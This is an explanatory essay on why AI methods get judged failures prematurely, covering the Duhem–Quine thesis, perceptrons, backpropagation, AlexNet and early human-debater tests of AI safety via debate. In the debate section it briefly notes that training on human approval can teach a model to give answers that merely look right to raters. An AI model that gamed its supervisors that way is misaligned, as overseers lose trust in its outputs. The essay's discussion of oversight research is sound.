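# Methods judged failures too early and later revived with more effort or scale

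## What it means to judge a method a failure

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), from New York University, reported that judges answered hard questions about short stories about as well without a written debate as with one. Each debate gave an argument for the right answer, an argument for a wrong one and a rebuttal of each. A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, reported that a longer form of debate did help. Two debaters and a judge wrote back and forth until the judge was ready to decide. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. The studies differed in more than the length of the debates, because the 2022 judges could skim the story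 for a few minutes while the 2023 judges never saw it, and the two studies compared debate with different things. The later result therefore shows that the earlier one could not settle whether debate helps people, though it does not refute the earlier result.

A *negative verdict* is a conclusion, in a paper or across a whole field, that a method does not work or is not worth pursuing. Such verdicts are routine in artificial intelligence research. A team tries an idea, sees no benefit, and says so or quietly moves on. Many of these verdicts are sound, but others have turned out badly wrong. Much of the field gave up on neural networks in the 1970s, and neural networks now underlie nearly all of AI. Whether a negative verdict is sound or hasty depends mostly on what exactly the researchers claimed and how much they had tried before they claimed it.

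### Models, scale and baselines

A machine-learning *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. During *training*, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Researchers choose other settings, called *hyperparameters*, before training starts, such as the size of the model or of each adjustment. According to *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024), hyperparameters fix the set of functions that a system can learn, so a bad choice can rule out success before training begins. *Scale* means the number of weights, the quantity of training data and the amount of computation.

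Whether a model has done well depends on the *baseline*, which is what it is compared with. One baseline in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) was a basic text classifier with a log loss of 0.432. (Log loss is a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower is better.) An AI model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the predictions of the two, which reduced the loss to 0.361. That was an improvement, but the same program would have counted as a failure against a baseline of 0.35.

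### One experiment, many assumptions

A method can only be tested through an *implementation*, which is one complete set of choices about how to carry it out, including the model, data and settings. For example, debate is the idea that two opponents arguing before a less expert judge will expose each other's false claims. To test it, somebody has to decide who the debaters are, how many turns they get, what the judge may read and which questions to use. A failed experiment directly shows that the implementation failed, but concluding that the method is a failure requires a further argument.

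In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. For example, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarized ray of light runs parallel to its plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam meeting its own reflection from a glass plate should in certain conditions produce dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also rested on other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's assumption by using the average potential energy as the measure instead.

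The logic is short. Let M be the hypothesis about the method and A₁ to Aₙ the other assumptions behind the experiment. The expected result E follows only from all of them together:

(M ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → E

If E does not occur, all that follows is

¬M ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ

which means that at least one of them is false.

Duhem made this argument about physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended it to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Quine held that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that a person can hold on to any statement by changing enough of the others. Philosophers often discuss the two positions together as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

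Blaming the other assumptions is only sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory's predictions, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan does not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Duhem had no rule for telling such cases apart. The philosopher Milena Ivanova explains that he thought scientists must ultimately rely on intuition, though later philosophers have proposed strategies for locating the error.

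When a machine learning method appears to fail, the fault may instead lie in the implementation, the model, the task or the measurement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training systems by reward, similarly says that a failure can come from the problem definition, the algorithm, the implementation or the evaluation protocol, and that the symptoms may look the same. It recommends finding the layer at fault before changing the algorithm. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide to working with AI research agents, tells the agents to change one variable per experiment and run quick sanity checks before full benchmarks, which makes the fault easier to find. Without such checks, a researcher could mistake a program that runs out of memory for a method that does not scale.

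Negative results still have some value. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient to find the illness, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and check each wheel. Machine-learning researchers are often closer to the watchmaker, because they can swap the model, keep everything else the same and run the experiment again.

How an idea is implemented also affects the result less often than one might fear. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models each carry out the same 66 ideas for improving a program. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, measured against the spread of outcomes on the same task, and 25 pairs had identical scores. The large exceptions were ideas that left important choices open and runs that went wrong, for example because one model set its own time limit and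 stopped before training had finished. Most of the 66 ideas were small changes to programs for old data-science competitions. A loosely specified method such as debate, where the implementer decides nearly everything, looks much more like the exceptions.

### Four claims inside "it doesn't work"

"It doesn't work" can mean at least four things, which need very different amounts of evidence.

A single experiment can support the claim that *this implementation failed*, provided that the code did what the researchers intended and the measurement could have detected a success. Experiments do not always meet these conditions. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents try to rediscover known scientific findings, lists ways in which agents fail to do so. Some agents leave out a critical control condition or introduce a bug that corrupts the results. Some run too few samples for any pattern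 to show, or write the script and never run it. Others do everything properly but then overlook the trend in their data. Human researchers can make all of these mistakes too.

The claim that "no implementation we tried worked" rests on a list of what the researchers varied, over what range and with how much tuning. The number of attempts can mislead. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes an AI agent whose task was to map one person's brain recordings onto another's. The agent tried a neural network, then the same kind of network with larger batches of data, then a smaller version, and each time the program ran out of time. Wang's system filed all three as one failed route because they were variants of one design and hit the same limit. The fourth attempt used ordinary least-squares regression and passed. Tuning can also mislead. *Between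 Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that two sets of hyperparameter experiments can support contradictory conclusions about which of two algorithms is better.

*No implementation works at today's scale.* This claim covers implementations that nobody has tried, but only with current models, data and computing power. Supporting it takes a broad search and some evidence about what is missing, such as results from models of several sizes, or a test showing that current models lack a skill the method needs. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, they found no difference between debate and a single adviser. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough, or that they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions. In the second case, the result would apply only to their own implementation. Even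 a well-supported claim of this type stops applying as models improve.

Failed experiments, however many there are, cannot establish that no implementation of a method can work. That takes a proof, or an argument from principle that covers every possible implementation, and its conclusion applies only if its premises fit the method people actually use. For example, computer scientists have proved that any procedure that sorts a list of n items purely by comparing them needs, in the worst case, on the order of n log n comparisons. Radix sort can beat that bound on lists of short whole numbers without contradicting the proof, because it sorts them digit by digit and never compares one number with another.

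Wang's scheme for recording failed research attempts uses similar levels, classing each failure as local, limited to a certain regime or general. Each record also includes a recommendation to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. On 38 scientific coding tasks, agents that received one such record after a failed attempt solved 14, while agents that just tried again solved 12. This small gain is weak evidence that careful labelling helps, though labelling takes little effort.

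Researchers go wrong when they have evidence for one of these claims and state a stronger one. After a first experiment with one argument per side, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at NYU (2022) wrote in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* that their negative result "may be specific to the chosen task set-up" and that debate might need several turns. Within a few months they added a single round of rebuttals, again without success, and this time overstated the result, writing in their abstract that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading questions.

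### Negative results for new and for existing methods

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual null hypothesis in machine learning, that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is negative when researchers cannot reject this hypothesis. A method can therefore work well and still yield a negative result, because an older method works equally well. Failing to reject the hypothesis also does not show that it is true, since a small or noisy experiment can fail to detect a real improvement.

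Karl and colleagues then distinguish negative results by the history of the method. In a *novel-method negative result*, a newly proposed method does not beat the best existing ones. In an *existing-method negative result*, an established method does worse than people expected, either in a replication or because researchers have found a specific weakness. Their main example of the second kind is a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The training signal in these networks tends to shrink as it passes back through the steps, so they learn poorly over long sequences. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network to address this weakness.

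A verdict of failure is harder to trust for a new method than for an established one. An established method has worked somewhere, so when it fails, researchers can compare the failing case with a working one. A new method has no working case to compare against, and often only its inventors have tried it, in one or two forms. Because a paper about a method that performs worse than its rivals is hard to publish, they may drop it without telling anyone, and then outsiders can't know how hard they tried.

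Karl and colleagues want the field to publish more negative results, and they take up an obvious objection. Perhaps the method failed only because of poor tuning, an unsuitable test problem or a bug. They answer that positive results have the same weakness, since a small gain can come from a lucky setting or a well-chosen dataset, and that careful experiments are the cure in both cases. This is right about the individual experiment. It overlooks a difference in what people go on to infer. One sound success is enough to show that a method can work, whereas showing that it cannot means ruling out implementations that nobody has built. Karl and colleagues make the leap themselves when they expect that published failures will keep others away from a tempting idea "because they know it will not work". (They do add that anyone who still believes in the idea will have a better starting point.)

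### Premature verdicts and revivals

A *premature verdict* is a negative verdict stronger than the evidence at the time allowed. The method's later success or failure does not change this. A doctor who declares a drug useless after treating two patients has judged prematurely, even if a large trial later finds that the drug is useless. An engineer who concluded in 1995 that nobody could afford to train a network with a hundred billion weights would have been right, and that judgement is not premature just because companies now train such networks.

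A later success therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a method was judged a failure too early. The few famous reversals are also a poor guide to how often negative verdicts are wrong, because people rarely write histories of methods that were never revived.

It is better to look at *exploration depth*, meaning how many materially different implementations the researchers tried before giving up, at what scale, and with how much tuning. The three brain-recording networks in Wang's example amount to little more than one such implementation. How much depth is enough is a statistical question that depends on the strength of the claim that the method failed and on the chance that any single attempt would have succeeded.

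A *revival* is renewed work that gets positive results from a method after a negative verdict on it. It is easily confused with a different method succeeding at the same aim. Wang's agent eventually solved its task, but with regression; the neural networks it had abandoned still did not run in time. The result was welcome to anyone who cared about the brain recordings, but it gave no reason to revise the negative verdict on those networks for that task and hardware.

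Other cases are harder to classify. The long short-term memory network is still a recurrent network, so one could call it a revival of recurrent networks or a replacement for the older design. A workable test is whether the later version keeps the part of the method that its proponents expected to make it succeed. In debate that part is the opponent, who has a reason to expose false claims. A protocol with more turns or better debaters keeps the opponent, so it is still debate. If judges did better only because they had longer to read the story, debate would deserve no credit. Proponents need to specify the essential part before the results come in, because somebody who can redefine the method after every failure is doing what Quine described, and can keep believing that it works whatever the experiments show.

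## Neural networks, from the perceptron to 2012

Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s, and many gave up on them again in the 1990s. A *neural network* is a model made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections, loosely as nerve cells pass signals. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, introduced one called the *perceptron* in 1958. He expected it to succeed because it would learn its weights from examples instead of being programmed. The networks that succeeded in 2012 still learned that way, so their success counts as a revival of the same method.

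### The perceptron and its learning rule

Rosenblatt's first machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate "association units" and eight output units, according to Olazaran's thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which is based partly on interviews with the people involved. Fixed wires, placed mostly at random, connected the sensors to the association units. Only the weights between the association units and the outputs could change, and each weight was a dial that a motor turned.

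An output unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and compares the sum with a threshold θ. It outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise. After each example, the learning rule compares the output o with the correct answer t and changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)xᵢ

where η is a small step size. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both weights are 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and η is 0.4. The input (1, 0) should produce 1, but the sum is only 0.2, so the unit outputs 0. The rule raises the first weight to 0.6 and leaves the second alone, because its input was 0. The next time the unit gets this example, it answers correctly. (The threshold can be learned in the same way, as a weight on an input that is always on.)

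Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights solves a task, this rule will find one in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who became the perceptron's chief critic, later said he had not believed this at first. The result does not apply to tasks that no setting of the weights can solve.

The perceptron could do far less than its publicity suggested. The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented it to the press in July 1958, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have distinguished squares from triangles of the same size in random positions, because it treated two images as similar only if they overlapped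 on its sensors.

### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

The simplest task beyond a single threshold unit is "exclusive or", or XOR. The unit gets two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. That sets four conditions:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. For example, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the unit gets the first three cases right, but it wrongly fires for (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Raising the threshold to 2 stops it from firing for (1, 1), but also for (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it should fire.

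Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. They are called *hidden* units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. In the table, both hidden units give each input a weight of 1, and the output unit subtracts the second hidden unit's output from the first's.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit A (fires above 0.5) | Hidden unit B (fires above 1.5) | A − B | Output (fires above 0.5) |
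|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers already knew all this by the end of the 1960s. Olazaran cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins also knew that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a general way to train the layers in between.

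### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked which patterns a machine can recognise by combining many small pieces of evidence. Their perceptron has a set of detectors, each of which outputs 0 or 1 based on part of an image. A single threshold unit then checks whether the weighted sum of these outputs exceeds a threshold. The question would be trivial if one detector could use the whole image, since it could recognise the pattern alone. So they limited either the number of points a detector may use, which they called the *order* of the perceptron, or the width of the area it may cover.

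One of their theorems concerns *parity*, whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even. To compute it for an image of n points, at least one detector has to depend on all n. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. Shuffling the points never changes the parity, so the machine must still work after any shuffle, and so must the average of all the shuffled machines. In that average, the vote depends only on the number of black points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. But the vote has to be below the threshold for m = 0, above it for m = 1, below it for m = 2, and so on up to n. That takes n crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k is at least n. XOR is the case n = 2.

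The proof of the theorem about *connectedness*, or whether a figure is all in one piece, uses four long figures with the same middle and two possible versions of each end. The figure is connected if exactly one end has been changed from the original, and disconnected if neither or both have. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the vote for the original figure is −1, which correctly means "disconnected". Changing either end alone has to push the vote above 0, so suppose each change adds 2. The figures are too long for any detector to cover both ends, so changing both gives −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends as inputs. Minsky and Papert extended the result to perceptrons of limited order, showing that on an image of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would need to take input from many hundreds of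 points each.

These theorems are still true, but they support the strongest negative claim, that no implementation can work, only for machines with one stage of limited detectors and one vote. The book's introduction defines a machine that is not subject to this limit, the Gamba perceptron. Its detectors are themselves threshold units that can take input from the whole image, which makes it a network with a hidden layer. The book also contains positive results, such as a proof that detectors covering three points each are enough to tell whether a figure is convex.

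Minsky and Papert proved very little about networks with several trainable layers. In a passage near the end of the book, which Olazaran quotes, they saw "no reason to suppose" that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such networks. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They presented this as a guess. Readers who took it for a theorem dismissed a whole family of methods too early, on the basis of a limited proof and a hunch.

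David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, complained in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He also objected to their use of tasks such as parity, because Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception and people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair objection to parity as a test of a brain model, but it does not show that multilayer networks could learn.

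### Did the book kill the field?

The dates do not fit the popular story that *Perceptrons* showed neural networks could not compute XOR and research then stopped. Bottou (2017), describing his *Foreword* to a reissue of the book, decided that whether it killed the research was the wrong question, and that it was more interesting to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that the field was missing. But whether the book killed the research matters to anyone who wants to know how a method comes to be wrongly judged a failure.

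By 1969, two of the three main American projects had ended. One was Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented a learning rule for single-layer networks in 1960, and the group spent years looking for one that would train two layers at once. In 1962 Widrow reported a procedure that worked on a network of four units, with no guarantee that it would work on others. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Their single-layer rule was working very well in adaptive antennas, so in about 1965 the group switched to applying it. The rule later did well in telephone equipment too.

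The other project was at the Stanford Research Institute, where Charles Rosen's group had built a machine called Minos. They could not train more than one layer of weights either. When their money ran low in the mid-1960s, they hired a former student of Minsky's and turned to *symbolic AI*, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. They later built a well-known robot, Shakey. Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when the book came out, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

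A shortage of money and computers was a large part of the reason early neural network research stalled. According to figures that Olazaran quotes, the US defence agency ARPA provided about 75% of American funding for AI in the decade from 1964, and it favoured a few symbolic laboratories. A former official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions, and that Rosenblatt never attracted that much. The symbolic laboratories also had the best access to digital computers, while Rosen's group did not get one for simulations until 1964. Building larger networks in hardware was impractical because a machine with thousands of motor-driven dials would have been far too big.

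Still, the book's late date does not fully clear Minsky and Papert of blame. Minsky had published the main criticisms in 1961 and argued them against Rosenblatt at conferences, and Rosen recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that "some hostility" was behind the work, along with a belief that perceptrons were wasting research funds. But he insisted that the aim was to understand what networks were good for, and that AI researchers' preference for universal mechanisms had led people to read the book as proof that networks were useless. Minsky had been blunter in 1981, before the revival, when he told the *New Yorker* that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared "but our book put a stop to those".

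In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. This explains well why the verdict became so sweeping, but it is less convincing if it means that the technical difficulties were mostly a matter of interpretation. Widrow had no reason to want his own project to fail, and by his account he left because of the failure to train several layers. The problem was real, but a sound verdict in 1969 would have been that nobody knew how to train a multilayer network, not that it could not be done.

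### Backpropagation

Hidden units are hard to train because each training example gives the correct output only for the network as a whole. When the network gives a wrong answer, some of the hidden units may be at fault, but nobody knows what their outputs should have been. Threshold units make this worse. A small change to a weight usually has no effect, until at some point the unit switches abruptly from 0 to 1, so no gradual signal shows which direction is an improvement.

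*Backpropagation* avoids this problem by replacing the hard threshold with a smooth curve, commonly the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the error, and the chain rule of calculus gives its size. The program runs the network forwards, measures the error at the output, and then works backwards one layer at a time. To find how much a hidden unit contributed to the error, it multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve.

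The smallest possible example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. In this example, the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 1 and the correct answer is 1.

- Going forwards, the hidden unit outputs σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, and the output unit gives σ(0.622) ≈ 0.651.
- The error is 0.651 − 1 = −0.349. The slope of the sigmoid at the output is 0.651 × 0.349 ≈ 0.227, so the output's error signal is −0.349 × 0.227 ≈ −0.079.
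- Going backwards, the program multiplies this by the second weight, 1, and by the slope at the hidden unit, 0.622 × 0.378 ≈ 0.235. The hidden unit's error signal is about −0.019.

Each weight is then adjusted in the direction opposite to its unit's error signal, in proportion to the input it carries. Here both weights increase, the second more than the first. A single backward pass gives the right adjustment for every weight. Without it, a researcher could nudge the weights one at a time and measure the effect, but a network with 10,000 weights would need 10,000 trial runs for each step.

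Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his doctoral thesis at Harvard in 1974. Olazaran recounts that Werbos tried to apply it to neural networks and met resistance to the idea. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it again in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, and this time people adopted it. Their demonstrations included XOR. In 1985 Hinton and two other colleagues had trained hidden units with a different and slower method, the Boltzmann machine, so the belief that hidden units could not be trained was already weakening.

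Backpropagation might have been found sooner. Papert told Olazaran that improving a system by small steps, or "hill-climbing", had been familiar for years, and control engineers had used related techniques since the 1950s. Widrow and Rosenblatt were capable and highly motivated, but they did not find it. Their many attempts varied the adjustment procedure and mostly kept the hard threshold, so they explored less than the years of work suggest. Rumelhart and his colleagues built on Widrow and Hoff's own rule, which already measured the error before applying the threshold.

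In a new chapter for the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert objected that the demonstrations were all toy problems. Papert pointed out that the XOR network had needed 2,232 training steps to learn four cases. They argued that nobody had a theory showing that such networks would keep working at a realistic size, and that hill-climbing was notorious for working on easy problems and failing on hard ones. They had made the same complaint in the 1969 book about experiments that ignored what would happen "as soon as the small model is scaled up".

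Minsky and Papert were right that small successes do not show that a method scales. But one clear success was enough to refute their guess that multilayer learning was sterile, and the 1986 results provided it. Finding out how far multilayer learning could go would take experiments on much larger networks.

### The second loss of confidence

Networks with a few hidden layers found practical uses. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s a descendant was reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. Networks with more layers often learned badly, although they should have done better because each layer can build on the features the previous one has found.

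One reason is visible in the small example above, where the error signal shrank from 0.079 to 0.019 in a single step back. Every layer multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the sigmoid, and that slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, then after three layers at most 0.25³, or about 1/64, of the signal is left. After ten layers it is

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

which is less than a millionth. The layers nearest the input hardly change, and those above them have to make do with whatever features the random starting weights happen to produce. Bigger weights do not reliably help, because they push the units onto the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero, or else make the signal explode. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in a 1991 thesis. Bengio and colleagues' 1994 paper on recurrent networks describes the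 same effect over time steps.

LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recalled in their 2015 review *Deep Learning* that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s. Many thought that training would get stuck at poor solutions. Rival methods such as support vector machines had cleaner mathematics and did as well or better on the modest datasets of the time. The cheque readers kept working, and they were strong evidence that a network with several layers could learn useful features from raw images. But people could treat them as a special case, because LeCun's *convolutional* design built in a lot of knowledge about images. It slides the same small detectors across the whole picture, which leaves far fewer weights to learn.

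### From pretraining to AlexNet

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained a deep network one layer at a time, then adjusted all the layers together. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. This *pretraining* gave the layers near the input sensible starting weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network had an error rate of 1.25%, against 1.4% for a support vector machine. The margin was small, but the result renewed interest in deep networks.

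Pretraining turned out to be unnecessary. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed that much of the trouble came from how researchers chose the random starting weights. Scaling these weights to the number of connections into and out of each layer keeps signals roughly the same size in both directions. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported good results from deep networks built with *rectified linear units*, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged. The slope for positive sums is exactly 1, so multiplying by it at each layer does not shrink the signal.

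Some of the old networks had also only needed more training. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA trained plain multilayer networks with ordinary backpropagation, an old-fashioned S-shaped activation function and no pretraining. They used a graphics processor (GPU), a chip made for video games that does thousands of similar calculations at once, and trained the networks on freshly distorted copies of the MNIST digits. A network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights reached an error of 0.35%. A shrunken error signal still shows which way to adjust the weights, and fast hardware lets a network make enough small adjustments to reach a low error.

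The 2012 ImageNet competition convinced the wider field. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began publishing in 2009, supplied the annual competition with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, with eight layers of weights and 60 million adjustable numbers. They trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Their best entry, which averaged several networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

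AlexNet also shows why the 1969 theorems in *Perceptrons* were no obstacle. The theorems assume a network that combines the outputs of its local detectors only once, to make its decision. AlexNet's first-layer detectors are much like those in the book, since each receives input from only 11 by 11 pixels, but later layers combine their outputs repeatedly until units near the top respond to the whole picture.

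### Scale, small fixes and the price of finding out

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of some of their choices separately. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring units lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Spreading the network over two GPUs, instead of training one with half as many detectors on a single GPU, lowered it by the same amount. Changing how the network summarised neighbouring detectors lowered it by 0.3 points. None of these comes close to explaining a lead of nearly 11 points. Without *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, the network memorised its training images to a damaging extent. A network of that size therefore needed this small fix to be useful, though the fix would have had little point in a network too small to memorise its training images.

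Fixes can also improve results substantially without more data or a larger network. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 postcode reader, then added rectified units, dropout, a newer training rule and shifted copies of the images. He kept the original 7,291 training images and about the same size of network, and the error fell from roughly 4% to 1.6%. LeCun and colleagues could have run all these changes in 1989 if they had thought of them. But their training run took three days, while Karpathy's rebuilt version, before the updates, took about 90 seconds on a laptop. Faster hardware allowed larger networks and let researchers try many more ideas, which is probably how they found most of the fixes.

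Papert wrote that the neural network demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and a rough calculation suggests he was right. The fastest computers of 1970 cost about $5 million and did about ten million arithmetic operations a second. Training takes about six operations per connection for each example, and somewhat more in a tiny network, where most of the computation goes into the smooth activation function.

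| Network | Operations to train | Time on a top computer of 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, 1986 | about 450,000 | under a tenth of a second |
| Postcode reader, 1989 | about 65 billion | about 2 hours |
| AlexNet, 2012 (one network) | about 450,000 trillion | about 1,400 years |

Even the IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used for his 1958 demonstration, which ran about 12,000 operations a second, could have trained the XOR network in under a minute. So a lack of money didn't stop researchers from testing whether hidden layers could learn. They were missing an idea, and a larger grant for perceptron hardware might well have been spent on more motors.

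It is harder to judge whether the postcode reader could have been built in 1970. Spread over five years of constant use, a $5 million computer cost a little over $100 an hour before staff and electricity, so one of Rosenblatt's Navy grants would easily have covered a training run. On a more ordinary machine, a hundred times slower, the run would have taken about a week. But a team would have needed dozens or hundreds of runs to get the design right, as well as thousands of digitised images and time on computers that mostly belonged to other people. With ARPA's money, a determined laboratory could perhaps have built a machine that read handwritten digits after a few years of work, and that would have given it good reason to continue.

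No one could have discovered in 1970, with any amount of funding, that neural networks would beat every other method at recognising photographs. A funder who declined to build a giant perceptron that year acted reasonably, and the Navy official who thought such a machine would have been pointless was probably right. The mistake was to treat that decision as a finding about neural networks in general, when testing whether hidden layers could learn at all would have taken a few seconds of computer time.

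## Debate experiments with human debaters, 2018 to 2023

The idea of debate came before the models needed to test it, whereas researchers had enough computing power for a first test of multilayer neural networks before they had the idea. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models to argue with each other in front of a human judge, but no model at the time could hold a coherent argument. The main tests of the next five years therefore used people in place of the models.

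The three worked at OpenAI and were worried about how models learn from human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, the model learns to give answers that merely look right. Debate is one proposal for *scalable oversight*, methods that help a weaker supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable system.

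### How the game works

Two copies of a model each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards each copy for winning. After training, a user can take the model's first answer without holding a debate, because the model has learned to give answers that it could defend. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

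Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob takes the lead by proposing Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises the objection most likely to win, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The judge only has to evaluate the end of that path, rather than compare everything about the two places.

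They supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In the theorem, a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. If one debater may offer a piece of evidence x about a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some x exists that convinces the judge. These questions make up the class NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. If an opponent may reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form

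∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some x convinces the judge whatever the opponent says. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

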